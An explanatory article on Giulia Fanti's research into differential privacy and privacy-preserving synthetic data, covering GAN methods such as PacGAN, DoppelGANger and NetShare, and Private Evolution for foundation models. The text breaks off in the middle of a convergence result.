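# Giulia Fanti on privacy, synthetic data and watermarking of generative models

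## Who is Giulia Fanti, and what problem does the research address?

Giulia Fanti is an electrical engineer and computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh. She studies how people and organisations can share data without exposing the people it describes. Much of this work concerns synthetic data, artificial records that stand in for real ones. Generative models produce these records. They learn from examples and create new images, text or records that resemble them.

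Fanti earned her first degree at Olin College of Engineering and her doctorate at the University of California, Berkeley. She was studying privacy well before she worked on generative models, and her 2015 thesis was titled *Privacy-preserving Messaging and Search*. Her page on dblp, an online bibliography, lists several papers from those years on searching a database without revealing the query to its owner, and others on hiding who started a message. She later extended this anonymity research to Bitcoin. She is now the Angel Jordan Associate Professor of Electrical and Computer Engineering at Carnegie Mellon, with courtesy appointments in computer science and machine learning. She describes her group's focus as "the security and privacy implications of data transparency and sharing".

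Fanti has also advised the US government as a member of the Information Security and Privacy Advisory Board (ISPAB). This Commerce Department board advises federal agencies on the security and privacy of their own computer systems and reviews draft standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It has no authority over private companies. Fanti was a new member at its meeting on 28 September 2021, according to ISPAB's *Meeting Minutes* (2021). ISPAB's *Meeting Minutes* (2024) still list her as a member that November, but its *Meeting Minutes* (2025) for July do not, so she left between those meetings. She is a nonresident senior fellow at the GeoEconomics Center of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, and has twice been a fellow of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on Cybersecurity, according to the Atlantic Council's *Giulia Fanti* page.

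Fanti also has a commercial interest in the subject. She and her Carnegie Mellon colleague Vyas Sekar founded Rockfish Data with Muckai Girish and Nathan Haugo. The California company sells synthetic data to businesses and public agencies. It announced a $4 million seed round in January 2025, which brought its total funding close to $6 million. Its customers include Ford, Deutsche Telekom and US public sector agencies, according to *Overcoming Data Bottlenecks and Scarcity* (2025), a case study by the mobile operators' trade association GSMA.

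That case study relies on what the company told its author, so it should be read with some caution. Girish, the chief executive, says that synthetic data raised the accuracy of some customers' AI models by 20 to 30 percentage points, but gives no detail on which models or how anyone measured the gains. The synthetic records also supposedly keep the patterns of the real ones while revealing nothing about the real transactions or the people behind them. Taken literally, this is impossible, because anyone can learn about people's spending from data that accurately reproduce their spending patterns. Customers get a dashboard with scores for privacy and fidelity (how closely synthetic data match the statistical properties of the real data). The scores draw on measures such as how often lines repeat in the synthetic file, which is a sensible check but falls far short of a guarantee.

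### Why useful data stay locked up

Rockfish's product addresses a real problem. In the GSMA study, Girish's standard example is a company that needs data held by a supplier, a customer or another division of the same firm. A telephone operator might want to share its network records with a vendor that is building a fault-detection model, but the operator's lawyers refuse because the records contain IP addresses and other details that point to individuals. Companies also withhold data because they don't want to show partners how their business is doing. Engineers therefore work with the data they already have, and Girish mentions a company that tested new products on data more than ten years old.

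Deleting names from a dataset is not enough to protect the people in it. In the 1990s Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, obtained hospital records of Massachusetts state employees from which the state had removed names and addresses. She bought the voter roll for the city of Cambridge and matched the two files on birth date, sex and postal code. Few people share all three with anyone else, and the people she identified included the governor. Almost any detailed record has some unusual combination of fields, and whoever releases a file cannot know what other files someone will match it with. Network logs are at least as exposed, because the times and destinations of a person's connections form a distinctive pattern even after a code number has replaced the IP address.

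A data holder could publish totals and averages instead of the records themselves. This is safer, but it only helps people whose questions the holder anticipated. An engineer training a fault detector needs individual rows that look like the raw log. A company could provide them by training a generative model internally on the real records, then giving outsiders as many artificial rows as they want. But a model can memorise its training data. If it reproduces a customer's record, or reveals that the customer was in the training data, the synthetic file has the same fault as the file with the names deleted. Releasing synthetic data safely therefore requires a definition of safe output, and most of Fanti's work on personal data uses differential privacy.

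### Differential privacy

Differential privacy (DP) is a guarantee that adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any output only slightly. The property belongs to the procedure that produces the output, and nobody can read it off a finished file. Let $M$ be a procedure with some randomness in it, and let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains one extra person. Then $M$ satisfies DP with parameters epsilon and delta if, for every such pair (taken in either order) and every set $R$ of possible outputs,

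$$\Pr[M(D) \in R] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D') \in R] + \delta.$$

Smaller values of epsilon and delta mean stronger privacy. If both were zero, the two probabilities would have to be equal, so the output could not depend on the data and would be useless. When delta is zero, practical methods therefore use an epsilon above zero.

Suppose a clinic wants to publish how many of its patients have a certain illness. The true number is 40 without Alice and 41 with her, because she has the illness. The clinic adds random noise from a Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve with a sharp peak at zero, whose height falls by a factor of $e^{\varepsilon}$ for each unit of distance from the peak. Alice's presence shifts the curve by one unit, so it changes the height at any point by at most that factor, which is enough to prove the method's privacy guarantee.

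Suppose a curious reader knows every patient's record except Alice's and starts with even odds that she is in the count. The published number is 41 or more.

| | epsilon = 0.1 | epsilon = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average size of the noise | 10 patients | 1 patient |
| Chance of a result of 41 or more, with Alice | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of the same result, without Alice | 45.2% | 18.4% |
| Ratio of the two chances | 1.11 | 2.72 |
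| Reader's new belief that Alice is in the count | 52.5% | 73.1% |

At an epsilon of 0.1, the reader learns almost nothing about Alice, but the clinic's published figure is typically off by ten patients. At an epsilon of 1, the figure is off by about one patient, and the reader gets a real hint about her. The permitted ratio grows exponentially with epsilon and reaches about 148 at an epsilon of 5, which is easy to forget when a paper reports 5 as if it were only a little worse than 1.

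The loss of accuracy under DP also depends on how many people a count includes. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 40,000 but makes a count of three useless. DP therefore distorts data on rare cases most, and these cases, such as a new kind of fraud or an odd network fault, are a large part of what Rockfish's customers want to simulate.

Delta allows the procedure to break the epsilon bound on events of very low probability, which many useful algorithms need to do. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data. Otherwise the definition would allow a procedure that picks one patient at random and publishes their whole file, because each patient has only a small chance of being picked.

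DP is especially attractive for synthetic data because anything computed from a DP output also satisfies DP, with the same epsilon and delta. Suppose an analyst applies some function $f$ to the noisy output. The result lands in a set $R$ exactly when the original output lands in the set of values that $f$ sends to $R$, and the DP inequality already covers every set of original outputs. So the clinic may round its number, and a hostile reader may combine it with the voter roll and any other file, and the guarantee about the clinic's procedure still holds. Similarly, if the training of a generative model satisfies DP, its owner can draw a million synthetic records from it, or give the model away, with no further loss of privacy.

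This holds only if nobody goes back to the real data, because each new query increases the privacy loss. Ten separate counts of the same patients, each at epsilon 0.1, add up to an epsilon of 1 in the simplest accounting, because a reader can average the ten answers and cancel much of the noise.

DP also leaves some secrets unprotected. It hides what one person contributed but reveals the general pattern by design. It therefore does little for a company that worries about revealing its total traffic or market share, and that worry is one reason firms keep data to themselves.

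### RAPPOR, the first link

Fanti's work with DP goes back to a collaboration with Google while she was at Berkeley. The clinic above sees everyone's true record and adds noise at the end, so the patients have to trust it. Under local differential privacy, a stricter arrangement, each person adds noise before sending anything. The inequality has the same form, but it compares any two values one user might hold instead of two whole datasets.

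Fanti, Pihur and Erlingsson (2015), in *Building a RAPPOR with the Unknown*, explain the idea with an old survey trick. A census taker wants to know how many communists live in the country without learning who they are. Each person flips a coin in secret. On heads they answer truthfully, and on tails they answer yes or no at random. A communist says yes with probability 0.75 and anyone else with probability 0.25. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, which corresponds to an epsilon of about 1.1. A single answer doesn't prove that someone is a communist, but the total can be used to estimate how many there are. If 30 per cent of people say yes, the true share is about 10 per cent. The random answers make this estimate less accurate. Among 10,000 people it has a standard error of about 87 people, whereas a trusted census taker adding Laplace noise at the same epsilon would typically be off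 by one.

RAPPOR, which Google researchers introduced in 2014, implements this trick in software. Chrome reportedly used it to track the distribution of users' browser settings and spot signs of malicious programs. The user's machine first converts a piece of text, such as a homepage address, into a row of bits. It then replaces some of the bits with coin flips and stores the result permanently. For each report, it randomises the stored row again and sends only the new version. Storing the row stops a collector from averaging the noise away over many reports, which would be possible if the machine added fresh noise to the true bits each time. Without the second randomisation, the machine would send the same row in every report, and a collector could use it to track the user.

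Fanti and her two co-authors removed two limits of RAPPOR, a system she did not invent. The original system estimated one variable at a time, so it could not show that a certain homepage tends to go with a certain piece of adware. Fanti and her colleagues recovered the joint pattern with expectation-maximisation, a standard statistical method. The collector starts by assuming that every combination of homepage and program is equally common. For each user's pair of noisy reports, it calculates how probable each true combination is under that assumption. It then averages these probabilities over all users to get a better table of frequencies, and repeats the process with the new table until the table stops changing. The collector can calculate these probabilities because it knows exactly how RAPPOR adds its noise.

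The other limit was that the collector needed a list of possible answers beforehand, so it couldn't discover software that nobody had heard of. In the new scheme, each machine also sends noisy versions of several fragments of its text. The collector estimates which fragments occur together and assembles them into whole strings. It finds only strings that many users share, because the noise hides one person's unusual entry.

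### From statistics to synthetic records

RAPPOR lets a company answer questions it has already decided to ask. A generative model is meant to capture the whole dataset, including relationships that nobody has yet thought to look for. Fanti's later research uses two kinds of model and a training method suited to data scattered over many devices.

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random numbers into artificial examples, and the discriminator tries to tell these from real ones. Each improves in response to the other until, if all goes well, the discriminator can do little better than guess. dblp lists papers by Fanti on GANs from 2017 onwards, several of them about synthetic network data, and GANs are also the core of Rockfish's product. GAN training does not by itself protect anybody's privacy, because a generator that copied its training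 records outright would fool the discriminator very well.

A foundation model is a large model that a company has pretrained on broad data and that others can use for many tasks, such as the models behind chatbots. A hospital that wants synthetic medical notes only has to steer such a model towards its own kind of notes, because the pretraining already covered English and the general form of a medical note. This can take far less information from the private records than training a model from scratch. Private Evolution, a method that other researchers invented and Fanti's group has built on, works this way. Any DP guarantee then covers the hospital's records, but not the people whose writing was used in the pretraining.

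Federated learning trains a model on data that no single organisation holds, such as what people type on their phones. A server sends a shared model to the devices. Each device trains it a little on its own data and returns the changes, which the server averages before starting another round. The text stays on the phone, but someone who examines the changes can sometimes reconstruct parts of it, so federated learning needs DP to guarantee privacy. Each phone must also train the model itself, which becomes demanding as models grow.

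## Can a GAN produce data good enough and private enough to share?

Between 2017 and 2022, Fanti and her colleagues tried to make GANs generate data good enough to replace datasets that companies would not release. GANs were already producing realistic images, and the group wanted synthetic network logs and other business records of similar quality. Newer models have since overtaken GANs, but they have similar privacy problems.

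### Mode collapse and PacGAN

A GAN often learns to produce only some of the kinds of examples in its training data, a failure called mode collapse. For example, a generator trained on all ten handwritten digits might draw excellent 1s and 7s but never a 4. An ordinary discriminator has trouble detecting this because it receives one example at a time, and each 7 is fine on its own. Mode collapse is a serious problem for data sharing because an engineer who tests a fault detector on synthetic logs can't tell that some faults are missing.

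Fanti and three co-authors proposed a simple remedy in *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan et al., 2017). The discriminator receives several examples at once, either all real or all generated, and classifies them as a group. A group of five 7s is evidence that the examples were generated, even if each 7 is perfect.

A small example shows why this works. Suppose the real data are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. One generator has severe mode collapse, never producing anything below 0.2 and spreading its output evenly over the rest. Another is only slightly lopsided, covering the whole range with density 0.6 on the first half and 1.4 on the second.

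Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of outcomes. For the first generator, the largest gap is on the numbers below 0.2, where the real data have probability 0.2 and the generator has probability zero. For the second, it is on the lower half, where the real data have probability 0.5 and the generator has 0.3. Both generators are therefore at distance 0.2 from the real data. If real and generated examples are equally common, the best possible discriminator is right with probability one half plus half the distance. This is 60 per cent for either generator, so training does not favour the better one.

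With pairs of numbers, the two come apart. A real pair contains at least one number below 0.2 with probability

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36,$$

and a pair from the first generator never does, so the distance is 0.36. For the second generator, picture the possible pairs as a square cut into quarters. The real data have density 1 everywhere. The generator has density 0.36 where both numbers are low, 0.84 in the two mixed quarters and 1.96 where both are high. It falls short of the real data in three quarters, which gives a distance of

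$$0.75 - \frac{0.36 + 0.84 + 0.84}{4} = 0.24.$$

The best discriminator is now right 68 per cent of the time against the collapsed generator and 62 per cent against the lopsided one. With packs of three, the distances grow to about 0.49 and 0.28. Training pushes the generator to reduce this distance, so packing penalises the missing region more heavily.

Lin and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A generator that starts at distance 0.2 can reach at most 0.36 on pairs, and generators that drop whole regions end up near that maximum. The proof assumes an ideal discriminator and a loss function that is unusable in practice because it has no useful gradient, so experiments are needed to show whether packing helps a real GAN.

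The main experiment used stacked MNIST, a dataset in which each image combines three random handwritten digits as its red, green and blue layers. There are 1,000 possible combinations, and a separate classifier counted how many of them each generator produced. The table gives the average count.

| Setting | No packing | Packs of 2 | Packs of 3 | Packs of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 78.9 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
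| Discriminator half the generator's size | 487.7 | 840.7 | 866.6 | 820.2 |
| Discriminator a quarter of the generator's size | 78.5 | 484.5 | 601.3 | 667.4 |
| Smaller networks, Wasserstein loss | 314.3 | 927.6 | 948.7 | 965.7 |

The result in the first row is striking, and the best rival method in that comparison found only 150 combinations. But it probably overstates the benefit of packing, because other researchers had got all 1,000 from an ordinary GAN with a large enough discriminator. The other rows are more informative. Packing helped in every setting, though bigger packs were not always better. Extra capacity can't explain the gain, because packs of four made the standard discriminator only about 0.3 per cent larger.

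### DoppelGANger

Network records have a structure that images lack. Each consists of some fixed attributes, such as a customer's internet provider and state, and a series of measurements over time. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Using GANs for Sharing Networked Time Series Data*, designed a GAN called DoppelGANger for records of this kind. It builds each one in four steps:

1. A small network turns random numbers into attributes.
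2. Another small network takes these attributes and generates a minimum and a maximum for the series.
3. A recurrent network, which produces a sequence piece by piece and keeps a running memory of it, generates the series on a common scale. It receives the attributes and the two limits at every pass.
4. The software stretches the series to fit between its limits.

The separate limits are meant to prevent mode collapse. In one dataset, daily views of Wikipedia articles, some pages always had more than 2,000 views a day and others fewer than ten. When the researchers put all the pages on one scale, the GAN produced curves of nearly the same height and shape. Giving each series its own scale helped, while the existing remedies they tried did not.

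A recurrent network that generates one day per pass tends to lose information about earlier patterns after a few hundred passes, which is a problem for the Wikipedia series because they run for 550 days. DoppelGANger generates several days per pass. At five days per pass, it needs only 110 passes.

It also has a second discriminator, which evaluates only the attributes. The main discriminator evaluates a few attributes together with hundreds of measurements, so it gives the generator poor feedback on the attributes. Adding the second discriminator made the generated attributes much more realistic, especially at the extremes.

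The other two datasets were home broadband measurements from the US Federal Communications Commission and records of computing jobs on a Google cluster of about 12,500 machines. One test on the Wikipedia data measured autocorrelation, which shows how closely a day's views track those of a week or a year earlier. DoppelGANger's mean squared error was 0.0009, against 0.0103 for RCGAN, the best rival, and 0.0190 for a plain GAN. DoppelGANger still beat every rival when it had 500 training examples and they had 50,000. The comparison was a little unfair to RCGAN, which ran with settings its designers had chosen for series of at most 30 steps.

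For the Google data, the researchers trained classifiers on synthetic records and tested how well they predicted the way real jobs ended. With one type of neural network, DoppelGANger's data gave 43 per cent higher accuracy than the next best synthetic data, but only 80 per cent of the accuracy from real data. An engineer could use such data to develop a method, but would want to test it on real records before relying on it.

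### Membership inference and the cost of DP-SGD

Lin and colleagues also tested DoppelGANger against membership inference attacks, in which someone tries to tell whether a given record was in a model's training data. Revealing this can be harmful in itself, for instance if everyone in the data has the same illness. On the Wikipedia data, the attack succeeded 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance. When the researchers cut the training set to 200 examples, the attack succeeded 99.5 per cent of the time. They concluded that data holders should train on more data, which goes against the common practice of releasing a small subset for safety.

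The 51 per cent is an average, so some people could still have little privacy. An attacker who was certain about two records in every hundred and guessed the other 98 would also score 51 per cent, and those two people would have no privacy. Researchers now usually report how many members an attack can identify while almost never mistaking a non-member for a member.

The team also compared generated series with the closest real ones and found clear differences, which suggests that the model was not copying. Later work shows that such checks are weak evidence of privacy. In *The DCR Delusion*, Yao, Krčo and colleagues (2025) made more than 10,000 synthetic datasets with three older generators, including a GAN for tables called CTGAN. Nearly all passed the standard tests of distance to the real records. But membership inference still worked well against many of the unusual records the researchers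 targeted, and it worked equally well whether or not the dataset had passed.

DP avoids this guesswork, and neural networks are usually trained with it using DP-SGD. Ordinary training takes a small batch of examples, calculates how each one would adjust the network's weights, and applies the average adjustment. DP-SGD first shrinks any adjustment above a set size, to limit each example's influence. It then adds enough random noise to hide any one example's remaining contribution. Each round weakens the privacy guarantee a little, so longer training needs more noise to keep the same epsilon. In a GAN, only the discriminator trains directly on real records, so only its training needs the noise.

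Under this treatment, DoppelGANger reproduced the weekly and yearly patterns in the Wikipedia data less well as epsilon fell, and further training made the results worse. The researchers concluded that existing DP methods "destroy fidelity beyond recognition". Earlier papers had reported that DP did very little harm to GANs, but they had mostly measured how well a predictor performed on the data, and a predictor can do well on data that have lost their temporal patterns.

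### NetShare

Fanti's group next turned to packet traces, the logs of individual messages crossing a network. In *Practical GAN-based Synthetic IP Header Trace Generation using NetShare*, Yin, Lin and colleagues (2022) found that earlier GANs treated such a log as a table with one independent row per packet. But packets belong to flows, sets of packets with the same source and destination addresses, ports and protocol. A video call can send thousands of packets in one flow. On a trace from an internet backbone, the four earlier GANs they tested never produced two packets from the same flow.

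NetShare solves this by joining the logs from successive measurement periods into one long trace and sorting the packets into flows. The addresses, ports and protocol become the attributes of a flow, and the times and sizes of its packets become its series. DoppelGANger can then learn from the result. To save time, NetShare cuts the trace into ten chunks, trains a model on the first and uses it as the starting point for models of the other nine, which it trains in parallel. Tags on each flow record which chunks it appears in, so that the connection between the parts of a long flow isn't lost when the trace is cut.

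The group tested NetShare on six public datasets, with up to a million records from each. On average, its distributions of addresses, packet sizes and similar features were 46 per cent closer to the real ones than those of rival methods. One neural network trained on NetShare's data to recognise types of traffic was 84 per cent as accurate as when it was trained on real data. However, NetShare generates only packet headers, and it does not model the back-and-forth of a connection, in which each message depends on earlier ones.

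To reduce the error that DP adds, Yin and colleagues first trained the model on a public trace without noise, then used DP-SGD only for a shorter round of training on the private data. The model needs fewer noisy steps because it has already learned what network traffic looks like. In the main test, the public trace came from a Chicago backbone link in 2015 and the "private" one from New York in 2018. The table shows the error in the synthetic data on a normalised scale. Without DP, the error was 0.10.

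| Epsilon | DP-SGD from scratch | Public data first |
|---|---|---|
| 24.24 | 0.35 | 0.23 |
| 27.35 | 0.41 | 0.12 |
| 36.28 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 93.52 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| 641.14 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| 1 million | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 100 million | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Public data clearly helped, though less when they came from a different kind of network. The exact figures are not very reliable, because the error should fall steadily as epsilon rises but instead goes up and down. Chance variation in training probably explains much of the difference between neighbouring rows.

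The bigger problem is the size of epsilon, which is 24.24. The paper calls this a moderate guarantee, but it allows one person's data to change the probability of an output by a factor of up to about 34 billion. As a formal promise this is close to worthless, though real attacks may be much less successful than the formula allows. Even with this weak guarantee, the error was 2.3 times as high as without DP. The paper acknowledges that this might not be good enough for practical use.

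### Are GAN samples private without added noise?

Deliberate noise does a lot of damage, but a company might be able to do without it. A GAN that has learned the general pattern from a million records should not depend much on any one of them. If the company publishes only synthetic records and keeps the model to itself, an attacker also has less to work with.

Lin, Sekar and Fanti (2022), in *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples*, turned this intuition into a theorem, which they had first presented in 2021. Suppose that an ordinary GAN learns from $m$ records and generates $n$ synthetic ones. Under certain assumptions, the output satisfies DP for any epsilon above zero, with

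$$\delta = \frac{O(n/m)}{\varepsilon\,(1 - e^{-\varepsilon})}.$$

The $O(n/m)$ means that, for a fixed epsilon, delta grows in proportion to $n/m$, so the guarantee improves with more training data and weakens with every synthetic record the company releases.

The proof compares two generators whose training sets differ in one record. The averages that a discriminator can compute from the two training sets differ by at most an amount proportional to $1/m$. If the GAN learns well, each generator stays close to its training data, so the two generators are also close to each other. Each released record gives an attacker another chance to tell the generators apart, which introduces the factor $n$. The final step converts the distance between the generators into a value of delta.

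But the guarantee is very weak. With a million training records, a thousand synthetic ones and an epsilon of 1, delta is about 0.0016 even if the hidden constant is as small as 1, and it should be far below one in a million. If the company releases as many records as it trained on, delta exceeds 1 and the theorem gives no guarantee. Lin and colleagues point out that publishing $n$ of the real records, picked at random, would give a delta of $n/m$ with epsilon at zero. So as the training set grows, the theorem's guarantee improves no faster than the guarantee for this procedure, which nobody would call private.

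A better proof might not strengthen the guarantee much, because the authors showed that for a single synthetic record and a very small epsilon, delta cannot shrink faster than in proportion to $1/m$. The theorem also treats the GAN's training errors as negligible, and nobody knows how to measure them in a real system. The authors concluded that data holders still need deliberate methods such as DP-SGD, and suggested that protecting only the released samples, instead of the whole model, might reduce fidelity less. Private Evolution later took this kind of approach.

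The same paper has a more encouraging result on membership inference. The upper limit on attackers' average advantage over guessing shrinks in proportion to $m^{-1/4}$. This fits the DoppelGANger results, where more data weakened the attack, but halving the limit takes 16 times as much data. The result also rests on an assumption about how training chooses the model's weights, which the authors thought unlikely to hold exactly. And because it concerns a record picked at random, it gives little assurance to someone whose record is unusual.

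### What replaced GANs

Diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step, now do much of what GANs used to do. They are more stable to train and soon surpassed GANs in image quality and variety, according to *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026). *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) describes GANs as no longer at the frontier but still useful in industry, because they produce an image in a single step and give fine control over it. Some developers also train diffusion models with a GAN's discriminator so that they too can generate an image in one step.

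Network researchers have moved in the same direction. *Packet-Level Traffic Modeling with Heavy-Tailed Payload and Inter-Arrival Distributions for Digital Twins* (2025) reports that diffusion models have very high fidelity and train stably, but are too slow to simulate a network in real time. *NetSSM* (2025) uses a state-space model, another kind of sequence model. Unlike NetShare, it can generate long sessions in which later events depend on earlier ones. But GANs are still used in commercial synthetic data, including Rockfish Data's product.

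Better fidelity has not brought better privacy. In *Quantifying the Privacy Implications of High-Fidelity Synthetic Network Traffic*, Tran, Li and colleagues (2025) tested NetShare alongside a diffusion model, a transformer and a state-space model. Membership inference success ranged from 0 to 88 per cent, depending on the model and the data. In the worst case, the synthetic traffic contained every network identifier from the training data, such as the addresses of individual devices. Doubling the training data could make membership inference more successful, whereas the DoppelGANger result was the opposite. Both findings may be right, because the new membership attacks relied on signals from the three newer kinds of model. Still, adding training data is not a safe way to protect privacy for every generator.

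Developers who want a real guarantee therefore still have to build in DP, but GANs are no longer the obvious choice. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) report that simpler statistical methods still dominate for tables. These methods choose a set of useful counts, measure them with added noise and build a synthetic table to match the noisy counts. For text, the best results come from using DP to fine-tune a language model that already writes well, provided there is enough private data and computing power.

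## How can foundation models produce differentially private synthetic data?

To fine-tune a language model with DP-SGD, the data holder needs the model's weights and engineers who can build DP-SGD's noise into a training pipeline. Many companies sell access to their best models but keep the weights secret, which rules out DP-SGD for those models. Private Evolution (PE) requires no training and uses a foundation model only to generate new samples and variations on a given sample.

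*Differentially Private Synthetic Data via Foundation Model APIs 1* (Lin, Gopi and colleagues, 2023) introduced PE as a method for images. Zinan Lin, by then at Microsoft Research, had previously been first author with Fanti on PacGAN, DoppelGANger and the theorem about GAN samples. Fanti was not an author of the PE paper, but her group later adapted the method to text on people's phones and worked out some of the theory.

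### How Private Evolution works

Suppose a hospital wants synthetic versions of its doctors' notes. PE takes six steps:

1. The hospital asks the model for a batch of medical notes, using a prompt that reveals nothing about its patients.
2. An embedding model turns every note, real or synthetic, into a list of numbers, so that notes with similar content get similar numbers.
3. Each real note counts as one vote for the synthetic note closest to it.
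4. The software adds random noise to each vote total, subtracts a fixed threshold and sets any negative result to zero. The threshold removes most candidates whose votes are only noise.
5. The software draws notes at random in proportion to their remaining votes. It can draw a popular note several times.
6. The model writes variations on these notes, and the process returns to step 2.

Here is one round with 100 real notes from 100 patients and five candidates. The noise has a standard deviation of 5, and the threshold is also 5.

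| Candidate note | True votes | Noise | Noisy votes | After threshold | Chance per draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 52 | −3 | 49 | 44 | 55% |
| Sprained ankle | 31 | +2 | 33 | 28 | 35% |
| Migraine | 15 | −2 | 13 | 8 | 10% |
| Snakebite | 2 | +1 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| Tax advice | 0 | +4 | 4 | 0 | 0% |

The real notes influence the result only through the vote totals. Removing one patient changes one total by a single vote, which the noise hides. With delta at one in 100,000, epsilon is about 0.73 for this round and about 2.6 for ten such rounds together. To keep epsilon at 0.73 over ten rounds, the hospital would have to raise the noise to about 16 votes, which is more than the migraine note received.

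The other steps don't weaken the privacy guarantee. The company that runs the model receives only notes that the noisy votes have selected, so the guarantee protects patients from that company too. But the two snakebite patients have already disappeared from the synthetic data, as rare cases often do under DP.

Lin and colleagues tested PE on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. They measured quality with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when generated images are statistically closer to real ones. PE reached 7.9 at an epsilon of 0.67, while the best earlier method, which fine-tuned an image model with DP, needed an epsilon of 32. Together, five classifiers trained on PE's images identified 84.8 per cent of real photographs correctly. However, a classifier that other researchers had earlier trained directly on the real photographs with DP scored 94.8 per cent at an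 epsilon of 1. Direct training is therefore probably better for someone who only wants a classifier.

PE did worse when the private data were unlike the model's training data. Lin and colleagues used a model trained on everyday photographs to imitate microscope images of lymph nodes. A classifier trained on the results detected cancer with 80.3 per cent accuracy at an epsilon of 10, against 91.1 per cent for DP fine-tuning and 50 per cent for guessing. Unlike fine-tuning, which can change what a model produces, PE can only select from what the model already produces.

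The private data must also be new to the model. If the hospital's notes were in its pretraining data, the model could reproduce them before PE counts any votes. Most companies do not disclose their training data, so Lin and colleagues advise using PE only on data that have never been online. For this reason, they tested it on 200 photographs of one author's two cats.

### Text on people's phones

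Federated learning requires every phone to train the model, but large language models don't fit on phones. *PrE-Text* (2024), by Hou, Shrivastava, Fanti and colleagues, moved the training to the server.

The server sends out embeddings of its synthetic texts. Each phone counts which of them are closest to its owner's texts, adds noise and returns the noisy counts. A cryptographic method called secure aggregation lets the server read only the sum over all phones. The server varies a text by hiding some of its words and having a language model fill the gaps. PrE-Text keeps the texts selected in each round and gives them to Llama 2, a larger model, as examples for writing two million more. This doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. The server then trains a small model on the synthetic texts and sends it to the phones.

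The researchers tested PrE-Text on four collections of web text, each divided among 1,250 simulated users. The table shows how often a small model correctly predicted the next token (a word or part of one). The two middle rows show results for an epsilon of 1.29.

| Training | Jobs | Forums | Microblogs | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public data only | 70.2% | 66.1% | 66.9% | 63.3% |
| Best on-device method | 70.3% | 66.5% | 66.7% | 64.5% |
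| PrE-Text | 71.8% | 67.2% | 68.0% | 65.0% |
| Private data without DP | 73.0% | 68.4% | 68.9% | 68.0% |

There was little room for improvement, so the differences look small. PrE-Text closed 36 to 57 per cent of the gap between the first and last rows, while on-device training was hardly better than using no private data, except on code. Raising epsilon to 7.58 added at most 0.6 percentage points to PrE-Text's accuracy.

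PrE-Text also put a far smaller load on the phones. On-device training sent 82 million numbers each way in every round, whereas PrE-Text sent about 800,000 to the phone and at most 2,048 back. Hou and colleagues report that PrE-Text reduced communication per round by a factor of 100 or more and computation by a factor of at least six. It also needed nine times fewer rounds, but the server had to do more work.

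The synthetic text can also improve models too big for any phone. Fine-tuning Llama 2 on it raised accuracy on the jobs data from 45.8 to 52.2 per cent, though the gains on microblogs and code were only 1.1 and 1.5 points. A weakness of all these tests is that Llama 2 may already have been trained on some of the web text, which is older than the model.

### Turning votes into preferences

PE discards the losing candidates, although a model can also learn from bad examples. *Private Federated Learning using Preference-Optimized Synthetic Data* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPri, a method that uses the losing candidates too. POPri adapts a technique that AI companies use to make chatbots more helpful. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training makes the model more likely to give answers like the preferred one. POPri replaces these human judgements with noisy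 scores from the phones.

In the main experiments, the server wrote ten texts for each of 1,800 prompts. Each phone scored every text by its average similarity to the owner's own texts, scaled the scores down if they exceeded a set limit, and added noise. For each prompt, the server took the text with the highest total as the good example and the fifth best as the bad one. The worst text would have been too obviously wrong to teach the model much, and noise could easily have swapped the best two. The server then fine-tuned Llama 3 on these pairs and repeated the process. PE's usual votes worked badly here, probably because often none of the ten texts for a prompt got any votes.

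Hou and colleagues also built a benchmark, LargeFedBench, to avoid testing models on text the models had already seen. It contains 134,000 speeches and debates from the US, British and Canadian legislatures and 57,000 abstracts of biology papers. They used only text published after Llama 3's training data ended and planned to update the benchmark every six months.

On the biology abstracts at an epsilon of 1, POPri reached 68.6 per cent accuracy, PE 66.3 per cent and the best on-device method 61.8 per cent. A model that used no private data scored 60.6 per cent, and one trained on the private data without DP scored 72.2 per cent. Hou and colleagues report that POPri closed 68 per cent of the gap between those two scores, against 52 per cent for earlier synthetic data methods and 10 per cent for on-device training. (PE's accuracy of 66.3 per cent would close 49 per cent of the gap.) On the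 speeches, POPri closed about 48 per cent of the gap.

To achieve these gains, the server needed about 13,500 seconds of GPU time per round, roughly 42 times as much as for PE. Each phone downloaded ten times as much data as with PE, though still far less than with on-device training. Too many rounds made the synthetic text less varied, and in one run of 20 rounds, the seventh gave the best match to the real data.

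Both methods struggle with users whose data the model cannot imitate. Hou and colleagues give the example of someone who writes only in Spanish when the model produces only English. That person's phone still has to score the English texts, and the scores may reinforce a model that is useless to that person. On-device training avoids this problem because it learns from the Spanish directly.

*Evaluating LLM simulators as differentially private data generators* describes a financial simulator that worked from private statistics about real customers. The language model's own assumptions about timing and demographics overrode those statistics.

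### Why it converges, and when more rounds hurt

Lin and colleagues proved that PE's output approaches the private data, but only for datasets in which every record appears many times. The copies give each record enough votes to stand out from the noise. Real datasets rarely have this much repetition, and the DP guarantee protects only one copy of a record at a time.

*Private Evolution Converges* (Gonzalez, Fanti and Ramdas, 2025) showed that the old proof needs this assumption. The proof required a synthetic record close to every real one, which is nearly the opposite of privacy. Without the repeated copies, a method that produces such records needs an epsilon that grows in proportion to the number of dimensions in the data.

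Their own proof asks only that the two datasets be similar as a whole. It uses the Wasserstein distance, the average distance one would have to move the points of one dataset to turn it into the other. For $n$ private records in $d$ dimensions, with no two points further apart than $D$, the expected distance is at most

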